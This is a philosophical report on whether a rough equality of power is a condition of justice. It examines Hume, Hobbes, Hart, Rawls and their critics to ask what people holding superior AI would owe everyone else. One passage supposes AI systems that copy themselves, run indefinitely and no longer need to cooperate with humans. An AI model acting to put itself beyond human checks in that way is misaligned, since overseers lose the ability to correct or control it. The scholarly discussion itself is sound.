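# Approximate equality of power as a condition of justice, and whether people with superior AI would escape it

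## What the circumstances of justice are and why AI raises the question

The circumstances of justice are the background conditions under which rules of justice have a point or, on some views, bind anyone. Philosophers usually count moderate scarcity and limited generosity among them. Some also count a rough equality of power, which advanced AI might remove. Suppose a small group commands AI systems that run its farms and factories, police its territory and fight its wars, so it needs no workers, officers or soldiers. Several million other people live nearby and cannot hurt or help the group, separately or together. The group may be kind to them and feed them well, but does it owe them anything more than kindness? Do they still have a right to their land, and would the group wrong them by taking it or by breaking an old promise to them?

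The best-known argument for answering no comes from Hume's *Of Justice*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume held that we would owe gentle treatment, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to make us feel their resentment. In the twentieth century, H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls also counted rough equality of power among the conditions that give law and justice their point, though neither drew Hume's harsh conclusion about the weak.

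### Justice and benevolence

"Justice" can mean little more than doing right, and in that loose sense the question would be dull, since nearly everyone agrees that the strong can treat the weak wrongly. The narrower sense is the one in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* article builds on a definition from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law: "the constant and perpetual will to render to each his due". What is due to a person is hers to demand, and whoever withholds it wrongs her in particular. Property, promises and rights all work this way. Usually somebody may also enforce the claim, whether she does it herself or a third party such as a court does it for her. (Only usually. A parent who shares out presents unfairly acts unjustly, yet nobody may force the parent to be fair. And in an extreme emergency people may sometimes force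 others to do more than justice asks.)

Benevolence is concern for other people's good, and it gives them no such claim. They can ask or plead for help. Benevolence may still be a duty. Hume thought the laws of humanity would bind us to give his weak creatures "gentle usage", so even on his view a man who tortured them for fun would be doing wrong. Justice and benevolence can therefore both impose duties, but only justice gives the weaker party a claim. If the food in the opening case is a gift, the group can send less next year without taking anything from anyone. If the food belongs to the people who eat it, halving the shipment is theft, even when half is plenty.

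Authors differ over how much justice covers. In *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*, a chapter of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume gives three fundamental rules: possession stays stable, goods change hands by consent, and people perform their promises. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book from 1971, wanted principles for a society's main institutions, including its constitution, markets and forms of property. These principles assign basic rights and settle how people divide the benefits of cooperating. In the AI case, Hume's rules concern whether the millions outside the group keep what they already have, while Rawls's principles would also cover whether they get a share of what the machines make.

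### The conditions themselves

No two lists of the circumstances of justice are quite the same. Between them, Hume and Rawls supply these:

- Moderate scarcity: there is too little for everyone to have all they want, but enough for cooperation to pay.
- Limited generosity: people care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers.
- Conflicting claims: people want different things done with the same resources, even when their aims are unselfish.
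- Transferable goods: one person can take another's possessions and get the full use of them.
- Coexistence: people live at the same time on the same territory and get in one another's way.
- Mutual need: people live better by cooperating than any of them could alone.
- Approximate equality: no one is so much stronger than the rest that he can dominate them for long without help.

Hume argued for these conditions by imagining one of them changed and asking whether justice would still be useful. Nobody owns air, though it is valuable, because there is enough for everyone. Where land is plentiful and water scarce, he noted, people may own the water but not the land. At the other extreme, in a shipwreck or a starving city under siege, people seize whatever will keep them alive, and Hume did not consider this a crime. He argued similarly for the condition about transferable goods. In *Justice*,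 an extract from the *Treatise*, he observed that nobody can take away our peace of mind, and that a man who injures another's body gains no use of it himself. Only external possessions can be taken by force and then used by the taker, so people most need rules about possessions. Rawls endorsed Hume's account and compared justice to courage, which nobody would need in a world without danger.

AI might disturb several of these conditions at once. It could affect scarcity, for example, since a sufficiently productive machine economy could in principle give everyone more than enough. But in the abundance Hume describes, every individual has plenty without effort and without anyone controlling access to it. If the abundance belonged to a small group, everyone else would still have something to claim and someone to claim it from.

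Approximate equality differs from the other items on the list. Abundance makes rules of property pointless for everyone, but when one party becomes overwhelmingly strong, the weak have more use for rules than ever, and only the strong may have lost theirs. Short summaries also tend to drop this item. Rawls's own brief version mentions only conflicting claims under moderate scarcity, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* article sums the circumstances up as moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Rawls's full list does include rough similarity of powers, so the summaries may omit it just for brevity, though few people would leave out scarcity for that reason.

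### Hobbes on why no one is strong enough

The premise of equality is older than Hume. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that differences in strength and quickness don't matter much, because the weakest person can kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, because prudence comes from experience, and equal time gives people equal experience of whatever they equally apply themselves to. He excluded science, the skill of reasoning from general rules, which he said very few people have "and but in few things". Superior AI could give a few people that skill in many subjects.

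Hobbes also considered what would follow if the premise failed. In a later chapter of *Leviathan* (Renascence Editions, online), he wrote that if there had been a man of irresistible power, there would have been no reason why he should not rule everyone as he saw fit. Hobbes was discussing God's right to govern and assumed that no human had such power, but a person with superior AI might come close to having it.

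### Exit and its three parts

In this report, "exit" means leaving the conditions of rough equality and mutual need. A person exits to the extent that others can no longer successfully attack him, others can no longer stop him by uniting, and he no longer needs their cooperation. These three changes are separate, and each comes in degrees.

Hobbes says the weakest can kill the strongest either by secret plot or by joining with others. A plot can work because even a king has a body and must sleep. A confederacy can work because people can combine their strength, and it can succeed without killing anyone. People who cannot get near a ruler may still be able to wreck his plans by blocking the roads or cutting the power lines.

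People are also tied to one another by their need for cooperation, which Hume described more fully than Hobbes did. In the *Treatise*, Hume wrote that society gives a person who would be feeble alone three things: power from joining forces, skill from dividing up the work, and protection against accidents from mutual help. AI that fights, produces and polices would offer its owner a substitute for each. Hume also imagined the extreme case, a creature who has in himself everything he needs to survive and reproduce, and thought he would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Rawls argued that since no one could have a satisfactory life without a scheme of cooperation, its terms should draw willing cooperation from everyone, including the worse off. That argument does not apply to someone who can live splendidly without the scheme. But Rawls also held that the rights justice secures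 are not open to political bargaining, and he stated that claim without reference to who needs whom.

A person can exit in one of these ways and not in another. A ruler might have automated guards that no assassin or army can get past, so that nobody can stop him, but still depend on farmers for food and on human doctors. If the farmers stop work, he has to bargain with them or force them back to it. The owner of a fully automated farm with no guards needs nobody's labour, but any three neighbours could ruin her by setting fire to the farm.

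Superior power is more complicated when a group holds it. Hume remarked that men, when united, have the bodily force in every country to keep women in subjection, but that women are commonly able to break up the confederacy and share in the rights of society. His explanation (women's charms and powers of persuasion) is dated, but his example still shows that a group's superiority lasts only while its members stay united, and that members have ties to people outside the group. If two dozen people jointly command an AI, they may have escaped the circumstances of justice with respect to everyone else on earth but not with respect to one another.

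It also matters whether the strong party is a person who has AI or an AI system itself. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, asked about AI systems that might one day count as members of a political community. They traced rough equality to human embodiment, because people can be hurt, die, and cannot be in two places at once, whereas an AI system could copy itself and run indefinitely. Their deeper worry was whether such a system would need to cooperate with us at all, and they recalled Aristotle's remark that gods do not need to live in the city. People who command AI are less like gods because they still have bodies, and their safety depends on the machines continuing to work and obey them. A holder of superior AI in the full sense, whom others can neither resist nor offer anything he needs, is therefore a limiting case. How close anyone could come to it is an empirical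 question, and the answer may differ for each part of exit.

### Three different questions

The question of whether exit frees the strong from justice combines at least three questions. Suppose the group in the opening case promised years ago, when it still needed its neighbours' labour, to leave them a certain river valley that it now wants. We can ask whether it has a duty to keep the promise, whether it would gain anything by keeping it, and whether it will keep it. The answers could consistently be yes, no and probably. A man who makes a promise to a dying friend, with no witness, may have a duty to keep it and nothing to gain, and may keep it anyway.

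According to the view known as justice as mutual advantage, justice is a set of restraints that each party accepts because all parties gain from them, so a party who stops gaining has lost at least the usual ground of his obligation. According to the rival view, justice as impartiality, justice is what one could justify to everyone affected, whatever their bargaining power, so the group's new strength does not release it from its old promise.

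In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide playing time between two musicians who disturb each other, an example Rawls later discussed. Matthew, a trumpeter, prefers both of them playing at once to silence, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence. Luke therefore suffers more if they fail to agree, which gives Matthew what Rawls called a threat advantage, and Braithwaite's method awards Matthew 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls then changed the example. If Matthew is a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas, the same method lets Matthew play whenever and as often as he likes. Rawls took this to show that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice.

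The drummer is in roughly the position of a holder of superior AI, since nothing the other party does affects him. The calculation may be quite a good forecast of what the violinist would get from hard bargaining, but it is much less plausible as an account of what he ought to get. A defender of mutual advantage can fairly reply that Rawls has not yet given the drummer a reason to stop drumming. But that reply concerns the drummer's motives, and whether the violinist has a claim is a separate question unless one already accepts that claims depend on such motives.

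Whether the strong will in fact comply is a separate question. People sometimes keep rules out of habit, affection or shame when doing so is against their interests, and they also break rules they sincerely accept. Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity", abandoning the kindness that was supposed to remain when justice lapsed.

Different evidence bears on each question. Philosophical argument and hard cases, such as those of severely disabled people and future generations, who can offer or threaten little, bear on whether the duty exists. Formal models help show whether the strong gain by complying, and experiments and the historical record help show whether they do comply. Evidence about AI helps show how far anyone could exit.

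## Hume's argument that justice is not owed to those who cannot resist

Hume's conclusion about the weak rests on a theory of what justice is for. He worked out most of that theory in the *Treatise*, without making equality of power a condition of justice. He added the example of creatures too weak to resist about a decade later, in the *Enquiry*.

### The convention in the *Treatise*

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a chapter of the *Treatise*, began from a mismatch between what people want and what they can do alone. A lion has a large appetite but also the strength to satisfy it, while a sheep is weak but wants little. Human beings want a great deal and have hardly any natural means of getting it, so they need society. (A holder of superior AI would be more like the lion.)

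Selfishness makes society hard to maintain. Hume thought philosophers had exaggerated how selfish people are, since most heads of families spend the larger part of their money on their wives and children. But he considered this kind of generosity almost as troublesome as selfishness, because each person favours his own family, which brings families into conflict. These conflicts are dangerous because possessions are scarce and easy to take.

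Hume thought that benevolence towards strangers is too weak to stop people from taking one another's goods, so the restraint has to come from greed itself. With a little reflection, people see that they will end up with more if they leave one another's goods alone than if everyone grabs. Each therefore holds back on condition that the others do. Hume called this a convention and insisted that it needs no promise. Two men rowing a boat each pull because the other does, though neither has promised anything. Languages and money developed in a similar way, as people gradually learned that they could count on one another.

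In Hume's view, the ideas of property, right and obligation make sense only once the convention exists. This is why he called justice an artificial virtue, one that depends on human arrangements. Powell and Yaffe explain in *Reid on Favors, Injuries, and the Natural Virtue of Justice* that Hume thought even returning something that fell from a man's pocket is morally good only because of social conventions.

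Hume's *Treatise* does not name equality of power among the sources of justice, but the convention it describes is conditional. Leaving another man's goods alone serves my interest "provided he will act in the same manner with regard to me". If he could never take anything of mine, whatever I did to him, I would gain nothing from his restraint and would not have that reason to restrain myself in return. Similarly, a rower who fits an engine to the boat no longer needs the other man to row. So the *Treatise* already suggests that the strong would have no motive to set up rules with the powerless.

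Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, stresses that Hume gave one explanation of why people set up the rules of justice and another of why they think justice a virtue. People first set up the rules out of self-interest, but they approve of those who keep them because they sympathise with the public interest. Sympathy here is the capacity to take on other people's feelings, and it makes people uneasy about an injustice to a stranger even when they lose nothing by it.

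### Cases in which justice lapses

In the *Enquiry* Hume claimed that public usefulness is the sole origin of justice. To support this, he imagined cases of abundance and shipwreck, and also people so generous that each cared as much for everyone else as for himself. Nobody would ask for a promise from a neighbour who already wanted to help, or put up a boundary stone between their fields. He thought close families come near to this, and religious enthusiasts had often tried holding goods in common until selfishness returned.

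Hume then imagined a virtuous man who falls among ruffians, far from any law. The man may seize any sword or shield he can reach, whoever owns it, because respecting property would no longer protect him or anybody else. Similarly, in war, the two sides abandon justice when it stops being useful to them and adopt the laws of war. If the enemy doesn't follow even those laws, they no longer bind the other side either. Hume concluded from these cases that making justice useless also removes the obligation to be just: "By rendering justice totally useless, you thereby totally destroy its essence".

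In most of these cases, the rules of justice no longer help anyone. The case of the weak creatures is different, because they would still gain a great deal from them.

### The creatures who are rational but cannot resist

Hume asked his readers to imagine a species living among us, rational but so inferior in strength of body and mind that it could never resist. His argument about such creatures has roughly these steps:

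1. Rules of justice oblige people only where the rules are useful.
2. Between two parties, the rules are useful only if each can make the other suffer for breaking them.
3. The creatures can never make us suffer for anything we do to them.
4. So rules of justice between us and them would be useless, and we have no obligation of justice to them.

Hume's cases, such as abundance and shipwreck, support the link between obligation and usefulness. He gave no separate argument that usefulness requires power on both sides, though his conclusion about those who cannot resist depends heavily on that claim.

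Hume leaves the creatures out mainly because they are "incapable of all resistance". Their minds are weaker than ours, but he calls them "rational", so his reason cannot be that they would not understand a rule. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, points out that they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior position. They are also "intermingled with men", so we cannot avoid dealing with them. The wholly self-sufficient beings he imagined shortly afterwards, by contrast, have no dealings with anyone.

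Hume's "resentment" is more specific than anger. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, explains that for Hume it is a violent passion that makes the injured party want the injurer punished. Hume supposed only that the creatures could never make us feel the effects of their resentment, even "upon the highest provocation". He did not deny that they feel it, and they may have every reason to. This is a demanding condition. A people who would put up with almost anything, but would poison the wells if someone took their children, are not powerless in this sense.

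Hume leaves the creatures only "gentle usage" under "the laws of humanity". "Usage" meant treatment, and "humanity" meant something close to kindness. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755, which Zagorac cites, gives "benevolence, tenderness" as one sense of "humanity". Hume did not say how gentle the treatment must be, or what should happen when kindness to the creatures is burdensome.

The words "properly speaking" confine the denial to justice in the strict sense, which for Hume mainly concerns property and promises. On his view, someone who calls it unjust to starve the creatures is speaking loosely about a real wrong. The qualification does not give the creatures much, though, because Hume immediately added that they could not have "any right or property, exclusive of such arbitrary lords". They could have no right against us, but if "exclusive of" means "shutting out", as it seems to,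 they might still own things as against one another. Hume allowed elsewhere in the chapter that rules can keep order within one society and lose their force just outside it.

Hume also refused to call our dealings with the creatures society, which he said "supposes a degree of equality". His account of convention makes this a substantive point, because conventions arise between parties who each have something to offer or withhold. When one side commands and the other obeys, they have nothing to settle. Hume wrote that our permission would be the only "tenure" by which the creatures held their possessions, using the legal word for the terms on which a person holds land. Baier notes how social this vocabulary is (command, obedience, tenure, resigning) and calls the relations quasi-social. The creatures live under our orders but are neither parties to the conventions that create rights nor beneficiaries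 of them.

At the end of the passage, Hume gave as his reason that "no inconvenience ever results" from using a power so firmly established in nature. He must have meant inconvenience to the strong, since a creature suffers an inconvenience when we take its food.

### Animals, colonised peoples and women

Hume thought that animals were plainly unable to resist human beings, and he left others to decide how far animals reason. But animals bite, kick and run away, and Zagorac observes that Hume himself credited them with acting to preserve themselves. She therefore follows the philosopher Arthur Kuflik's suggestion that Hume must have meant effective resistance. A bull may gore a farmer, but bulls have never forced farmers to change how they treat cattle. On this reading, creatures that struggle still count as unable to resist if their struggling does not change the terms on which they live.

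Hume's argument applies less straightforwardly to the peoples whom Europeans colonised. He wrote that the superiority of Europeans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with regard to them as to animals. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were wrong to see these peoples this way, but he did not say what the mistake was. The Europeans may have overrated their own power, or treated a temporary advantage as a fact of nature. Either way, the strong decide for themselves whether the weak are powerless, and they have an interest in deciding that they are. Hume called the colonised peoples "barbarous" and did not say what the Europeans owed them.

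Hume wrote that women in many nations are "reduced to like slavery" and cannot own anything. He thought they commonly escape this by dividing the men through charm and persuasion, so he did not require the weaker party to be able to win a fight, only to affect the stronger party's conduct somehow. Taylor adds anger, violence, theft and, at the extreme, suicide as means that she finds more empowering than charm.

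Hume also called the men's rule a "severe tyranny", although on his account it would wrong nobody. If women in some country really could not divide the men, his argument implies that they would have no claim in justice to property there. He could still condemn the men as inhumane, or their rule as bad for society at large, but he could not say that the men were withholding what already belonged to the women.

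Baier thinks that Hume had women in mind. In the *Treatise* he had written about the special duties of chastity and modesty that social conventions place on women, and had asked what restraint "we" should impose on them. This raised the question of whether women were parties to those conventions or merely subject to them, and Baier believes that question led Hume to add equality to the conditions of justice. Her explanation accounts well for the change between the two books, but it is less certain than she makes it sound, because animals are Hume's first example and the only one he accepts without qualification.

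### How powerless the weak must be

Readers disagree about how many actual people Hume's argument could exclude. Zagorac reports that Simon Hope takes the word "species" to mean that Hume did not think so great an imbalance of power could exist between human beings. On Hope's reading, rough equality of power draws attention to how much people depend on one another. This fits well with Hume's account of how justice spreads. Its rules begin in the family, then extend to several families when they join together and to separate societies when they start to deal with one another, in proportion to "the force of their mutual connexions".

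On Hope's reading, justice widens as people come to need each other, so the argument is harmless only while they do. The same reasoning suggests that justice could shrink if some people stopped needing the rest. Brian Barry, whom Zagorac cites, remarked that human beings could be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures if they met a species with advanced technology. The neighbours of people with superior AI may be in that position too, even though those people would be human and would owe their power to machines they had acquired. Hume said that reversing "any considerable circumstance" of the human condition can suspend the obligation of justice, and he did not require the reversal to have a natural cause.

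Taylor reads the creatures' weakness differently, taking Hume to mean that they cannot articulate a grievance or claim a right. We might assign them rights, but we would have to complain for them when someone violated those rights. If this reading is correct, Hume's argument applies to hardly any human adults, since a defeated and disarmed population can still say that it has been robbed. In *Resentment, Sympathy, and Indignation* (2019), Taylor defends justified resentment as a way of deterring injury and preserving human dignity, so she does not think of it merely as a threat of force.

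Taylor's reading is hard to reconcile with Hume's wording, however. He specified inferior strength of body as well as mind, and an inability to resist at all, which would be strange details to include if he meant only creatures who cannot make claims. Taylor herself speaks of the capacity to "effectively resent" violations of rights. Someone with superior AI could listen to an articulate complaint and ignore it. Whether the complaint was effective depends on whether an effective complaint must have consequences.

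Baier reads Hume more charitably, taking the exclusion as a warning. Children can have rights under conventions that only adults make, and the weak could likewise have rights under conventions made by the strong. On Baier's reading, Hume means that the weak cannot depend on this, because the rules serve the people who make them. This seems right as an observation about power. But Hume wrote that the creatures could not possess any right against us, and he called that a necessary consequence, so Baier's reading is more an improvement on the passage than a report of it.

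### How much protection humanity gives

Hume's defenders often reply that he excluded the weak from justice but not from morality, so our humanity would protect them. Zagorac concludes that this protection is real but insufficient. Hume thought our sympathy could reach any creature that can feel, but that we act mostly for people close to us, and he did not regard a man as vicious for failing to go further. He wrote in the *Treatise* that our kindness is naturally very limited even toward those close to us. Zagorac grants that he treated some benevolent acts as duties, such as a father's care for his children and the sharing of excess wealth by the rich, but she finds no general requirement to help whoever needs it.

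Gentle usage also leaves the inequality in place. According to Zagorac, people who show humanity in Hume's sense try to act considerately within the conditions that make someone inferior, but don't try to remove those conditions. Humanity also gives the strong no guidance about which of the weaker party's interests to respect, and she thinks the strong stop showing it when those interests conflict with their own. People with superior AI might send food every week to the inhabitants of a river valley and still take the valley, if their desire for the land were stronger than their pity.

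Kind people can also be mistaken about what is good for others. Zagorac takes an example from Michael Ridge, in which the crew of an advanced spaceship find rational beings whose planet faces ecological disaster. The beings know what is coming and would live no worse on another planet, but they refuse to leave. The crew move them by force, believing that they are doing good. Humanity requires only that the crew mean well, so they satisfy it. If the beings had a right to decide where to live, the crew would also need a reason strong enough to override that right before moving them.

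A strict follower of Hume could accept all of this and still deny that we owe the creatures justice, because it concerns only how well kindness protects them. But it does undermine the comforting version of his view, in which the weak lose little by having kindness instead of rights.

### Reid's objection and the best Humean reply

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, attacked the creatures passage in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788). Reid said he would have thought it uncharitable to attribute such a view to Hume if Hume had not stated it himself. He held that the best evidence that a theory of morals is false is that it subverts the practical rules of morals, and he thought Hume's theory did this by leaving a species without rights merely because it could not defend itself. He asked whether this was not to say that "right has its origin from power", which he considered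 Hobbes's doctrine.

Reid then found an inconsistency: elsewhere Hume based justice on its usefulness to ourselves or to others, but here he counted only usefulness to ourselves. The creatures would surely find just treatment highly useful. Hume could call justice useless only by leaving them out of the calculation, and his general theory gave no indication that he would do so.

Reid also argued from the word "resentment". In *Morals*, the essay that contains his reply to Hume, he distinguished being hurt from being injured. A person hurt by a falling stone or lightning does not resent it, if he is thinking clearly, because people resent only wrongs that somebody intended. Anyone who resents an act therefore already has the idea of injustice. If that is so, the creatures who resent us judge that we have wronged them, and we ought to ask whether they are correct, which does not depend on whether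 they can hit back.

Reid also disputed the cases Hume gave before the one about the creatures. He thought that starving people who divide their bread equally are doing what justice requires, and that anyone who survives at another's expense should repay him later if he can. Abundance shows at most that people cannot exercise one branch of justice where no property exists. Reid listed six branches, concerning a person's body, family, liberty, reputation, property and contracts, and complained that nearly all of Hume's arguments were only about property. If he was right, Hume's link between usefulness and obligation has much less support than it seems to, and a people who lost their claim to land would still have a claim not to be imprisoned or killed.

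Hume has a fair answer to the charge that he made right depend on power. Hobbes had argued that irresistible power would carry a right to rule. Hume gave the stronger party no such right. He called its will "lawless" and held that compassion restrains it. In his theory, rights come from conventions, and power on both sides matters because, like scarcity, it helps explain why people form those conventions.

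The inconsistency over usefulness is harder to explain away. A Humean might say that a rule of justice does good only as a practice that each side keeps because the other does, and that no such practice could start with the creatures. But the creatures would benefit if the strong left their goods alone for any reason, including habit or a sense of honour, and Hume knew that people keep rules for such reasons. He wrote of a "sensible knave" who generally obeys the rules but cheats when he would gain by it and do little damage to society. Hume admitted that he could not easily convince the knave that honesty would serve him better, yet he did not release him from the obligation to be honest. The knave does cheat within a practice that is useful to people in general, while the lords have no such practice with the creatures. That difference explains why the lords have made no rules for the creatures'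 benefit, but not why they would be doing no injustice by continuing without any.

The best Humean reply is probably to keep Hume's theory and give up the creatures passage, or at least its strongest sentence. Cruise's reading of Hume in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* (2020) makes this possible. On this reading, justice comes from conventions that solve important shared problems in a way we would approve of from the general point of view, a standpoint we share with others when we set our own interests aside. Cruise denies that justice is valuable because it promotes one's own interest, and argues that it extends well beyond property to promises, obedience to law, and threats and violence.

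If sympathy from that standpoint extends to the creatures, we could approve of a convention among the strong to respect the creatures' possessions and punish anyone who broke it. The creatures would then resemble the children in Baier's example, who hold rights under rules they did not make. Reid would still ask what the creatures were owed before the strong adopted the convention, and on this view the answer seems to be only humanity. A group with superior AI, by contrast, would have grown up under laws that already gave its neighbours rights. It would only need to keep the convention going, though it would no longer gain by doing so.

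## Approximate equality in Hart and Rawls

Hume used inequality of power to explain why some rational creatures would have no claims of justice. Two centuries later, Hart and Rawls put the idea to milder uses. Hart, a British legal philosopher, used rough equality of power to explain why every society needs rules against violence and theft. Rawls listed it among the background facts about any society that needs principles of justice. Hart also described what life would be like without rough equality. Rawls hardly discussed that possibility, but much of his theory suggests that the weak would still have claims of justice.

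### Hart's five truisms

H. L. A. Hart looked for what is true in the doctrine of natural law in "Laws and Morals", the ninth chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). The doctrine holds that reason can discover rules that human law ought to contain. Its classical defenders relied on ambitious accounts of the human good, which for Aristotle included cultivating the intellect and for Aquinas included knowing God. Hart thought people disagree too much about such ends, so he started with survival, as Hobbes and Hume had. Most people want to go on living, and anyone who asks how people should live together takes this for granted.

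Hart then listed five obvious facts, or truisms, and the rules that people need because of them:

- Human vulnerability: people sometimes want to attack one another and are easy to hurt, so they need rules against killing and violence.
- Approximate equality: no individual can dominate the others for long without help, so they all need a system of mutual forbearance and compromise.
- Limited altruism: angels would need no rules against harming others, and devils would not keep them, but people are in between.
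- Limited resources: food, clothes and shelter are scarce and take work to produce, so people need some form of property. Because they divide up the work, they also need rules for exchange and promises.
- Limited understanding and strength of will: some people will break rules that benefit them in the long run, so those who obey willingly need protection from those who don't.

Hart called the resulting rules the minimum content of natural law. They resemble Hume's three rules about possession, transfer and promises, except that Hart put the ban on violence first. He asked what point there could be in having any other rule without that ban.

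### Why even the strongest need rules

Hart granted that people differ in strength, and still more in intellect. But he thought it important that nobody can subdue the others for more than a short time "without co-operation", because "even the strongest must sleep at times". He thought this fact, more than any other, made obvious the need for mutual forbearance. The best fighter in a village may win every fight he starts and still be better off under a rule against fighting, because without the rule he would need somebody he trusts to guard him while he slept.

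Approximate equality also makes punishment possible. People who keep the rules can usually overpower the few who break them, but if some individuals were vastly stronger than everyone else, the rule-breakers might win. Trying to punish them could be as dangerous as leaving them alone. Hart expected that the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their "protection". Several strong men would compete for scarce resources, but fear of defeat might keep an uneasy peace among them. They might also accept rules about matters not worth a war. Hart did not discuss a single strong man without rivals, who would not have that fear to restrain him.

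Hart thought relations between states illustrated this better than a story about giants and pygmies. States have differed enormously in strength, and for centuries this made organised sanctions impossible and confined international law to matters that did not affect "vital" issues. He left open whether nuclear weapons, once available to all, would make states more equal in power. States still had some law between them, so great inequality need not abolish law.

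Hart imagined people much stronger than others and "better able to dispense with rest", and said they might gain a lot from aggression and little from forbearance. Someone with automated guards would be in a similar position. The guards could keep watch while he slept, and he could perhaps dominate others without any human cooperation.

### Natural necessity

Hart argued that certain rules are a "natural necessity", against some legal theorists' claim that law may have any content. He meant that people who want to survive have good reason to adopt such rules, as long as human beings and their world keep certain features. He was not claiming that a system without them would by definition fail to be law, or merely that most systems happen to have them.

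The argument starts from the premise that people who live together want at least to stay alive. Because they are vulnerable and roughly equal, they cannot ensure their survival by force alone, and each does better if everyone shows restraint. If a society's rules did nothing to protect them, they would have no reason to obey voluntarily. And unless enough people obey voluntarily, nobody can force the rest to obey.

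Hart distinguished this kind of explanation, which gives people a reason for having a rule, from a causal one. A villager proposing a rule against fighting can point out to another that they are approximately equal in power. Psychologists might discover that no society can maintain a moral code unless parents feed young children in a certain way. That would help explain why the code exists, but it would not be anyone's reason for having it.

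The rules are necessary only as long as these facts hold. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, had already imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could extract food from the air. They would not need rules against violence or a basic form of property in the way we do. Equality of power does not appear in that passage, so Hart, like Hume, added it in a later version of his argument.

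In the crab example everyone has a shell. If only one person had one, his soft-bodied neighbours would still need a rule against violence, and he would lose only his self-protective reason for accepting it. He might still accept it for other reasons, since Hart thought that people obey such rules partly from prudence, but also from concern for others or respect for the rules themselves. Only prudence depends directly on what others can do to them. Hart's argument therefore implies that the very strong would have less reason to support the rules, but not that they would have no duty to respect the weak.

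### Societies that protect only some of their members

Hart warned that even among ordinary human beings, mutual forbearance need not extend to everyone. A society has to protect some of its members, because it can use force only if enough people cooperate willingly. Those people can then combine their strength to hold others down. They may even dominate a larger group, if they are disciplined and well armed and the larger group cannot organise.

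The masters may meanwhile treat one another with great consideration. Hart recalled an exchange in *Huckleberry Finn* in which Aunt Sally asks whether a steamboat explosion hurt anyone. Huck says no, and adds that it killed a black man. Aunt Sally is relieved and says that sometimes people do get hurt. Hart found close parallels in Nazi Germany and South Africa.

This warning implies that approximate equality gives the weak only limited protection. Hart stated approximate equality as a fact about individuals, and it can be true of every individual in a slave-owning society. No slave owner could control a plantation's slaves alone for long, since he had to sleep, but owners could do it by helping one another. Approximate equality therefore protected owners from one another without protecting the slaves from them. If superior AI allowed one person to dominate everyone else without helpers,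 it would remove a limit on individuals that has existed even in the worst societies, but subject groups have never been able to rely on that limit.

Hart thought that the legal institutions which make a society more efficient also increase the danger of oppression. A central legislature, courts and officials can adapt rules and settle disputes, but this centrally organised power may be used to oppress "numbers with whose support it can dispense". The size of that group depends on how much help the rulers need. A ruler who needs half the population to serve as soldiers, clerks and taxpayers has to give that half some reason to cooperate. If machines did those jobs, he could dispense with the support of more people.

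Hart seems to have thought that the excluded still have a complaint. In his earlier article, he wrote that people denied the system's basic protections would have no reason to obey except fear, and "would have every moral reason to revolt". He did not make this depend on whether a revolt could succeed. That moral reason is hard to explain unless someone had wronged them, so he seems to disagree with Hume here. But he did not develop a theory of what the strong owe. In *Laws and Morals* he allowed that philosophers might be able to show that denying all human beings equal consideration is irrational or dogmatic, but he did not pursue the question.

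### Rawls's version of the condition

Rawls set out the circumstances of justice in section 22 of *A Theory of Justice*, where he cited Hume and Hart and said that his summary added nothing essential to Hume's account. He defined these circumstances as the normal conditions under which human cooperation is both possible and necessary.

The objective circumstances are that people share a territory, have roughly equal powers and face moderate scarcity. The subjective circumstances are that people have different plans of life, which lead them to make conflicting claims. Rawls also included their limited knowledge, biased judgment and different religious and political beliefs, and he noted that even the ideals of saints can conflict as irreconcilably as any other interests.

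His condition of rough equality contains four claims:

- People are roughly similar in physical and mental powers.
- No one among them can dominate the rest.
- Everyone is vulnerable to attack.
- Others can block anyone's plans by uniting their force.

Rawls joined the first two claims with "or at any rate", so he seems to have thought that similarity matters less than the absence of domination. Someone who is a far better strategist than her neighbours still meets the condition if there are enough of them to overpower her. The last two claims correspond to two of the three parts of exit, and a person can escape one without escaping the other. Rawls did not say which of the four claims must fail for the circumstances of justice to stop holding. He also did not say whether those circumstances would then stop holding for everyone, or only between the dominant person and the rest.

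Like Hart, Rawls required only that no one person be able to dominate the rest, so a slave-owning society could meet his condition. He needed the condition to cover such societies because he wanted principles of justice that would rule out slave and caste systems.

### Why the condition fits badly with Rawls's theory

Rawls's main device for choosing principles is the original position, an imagined agreement among people behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, intelligence or strength, or even how advanced their society is, but they know that it is subject to the circumstances of justice. Read literally, this means they know that none of them will be able to dominate the others.

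It is unclear why Rawls's parties need that assurance. In Hume's account, rough equality gives a strong man a reason to accept restraints. Behind the veil of ignorance, nobody knows whether he is the strong man, so the parties have a reason to accept restraints whatever the real distribution of power. If they learned that one person in a million would command irresistible machines, each would almost certainly be one of the others and would presumably want more protection from that person.

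One could reply that equality of power affects whether people would keep the agreement. Rawls said that the parties avoid commitments they know they could not keep, and that a good conception of justice should lead people to want to act on it. The parties might reasonably doubt that someone with irresistible power would keep acting on it. That doubt is a reason to stop anyone from acquiring such power, but it does not show that his victims would have no claims against him.

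The condition is also hard to reconcile with Rawls's rejection of "to each according to his threat advantage", the principle that would let his jazz drummer play every evening. Rawls held that principles of justice must rank people's claims by features that do not depend on their social position or their "capacity to intimidate and coerce". Trial by combat also ranks claims, but people accept principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning.

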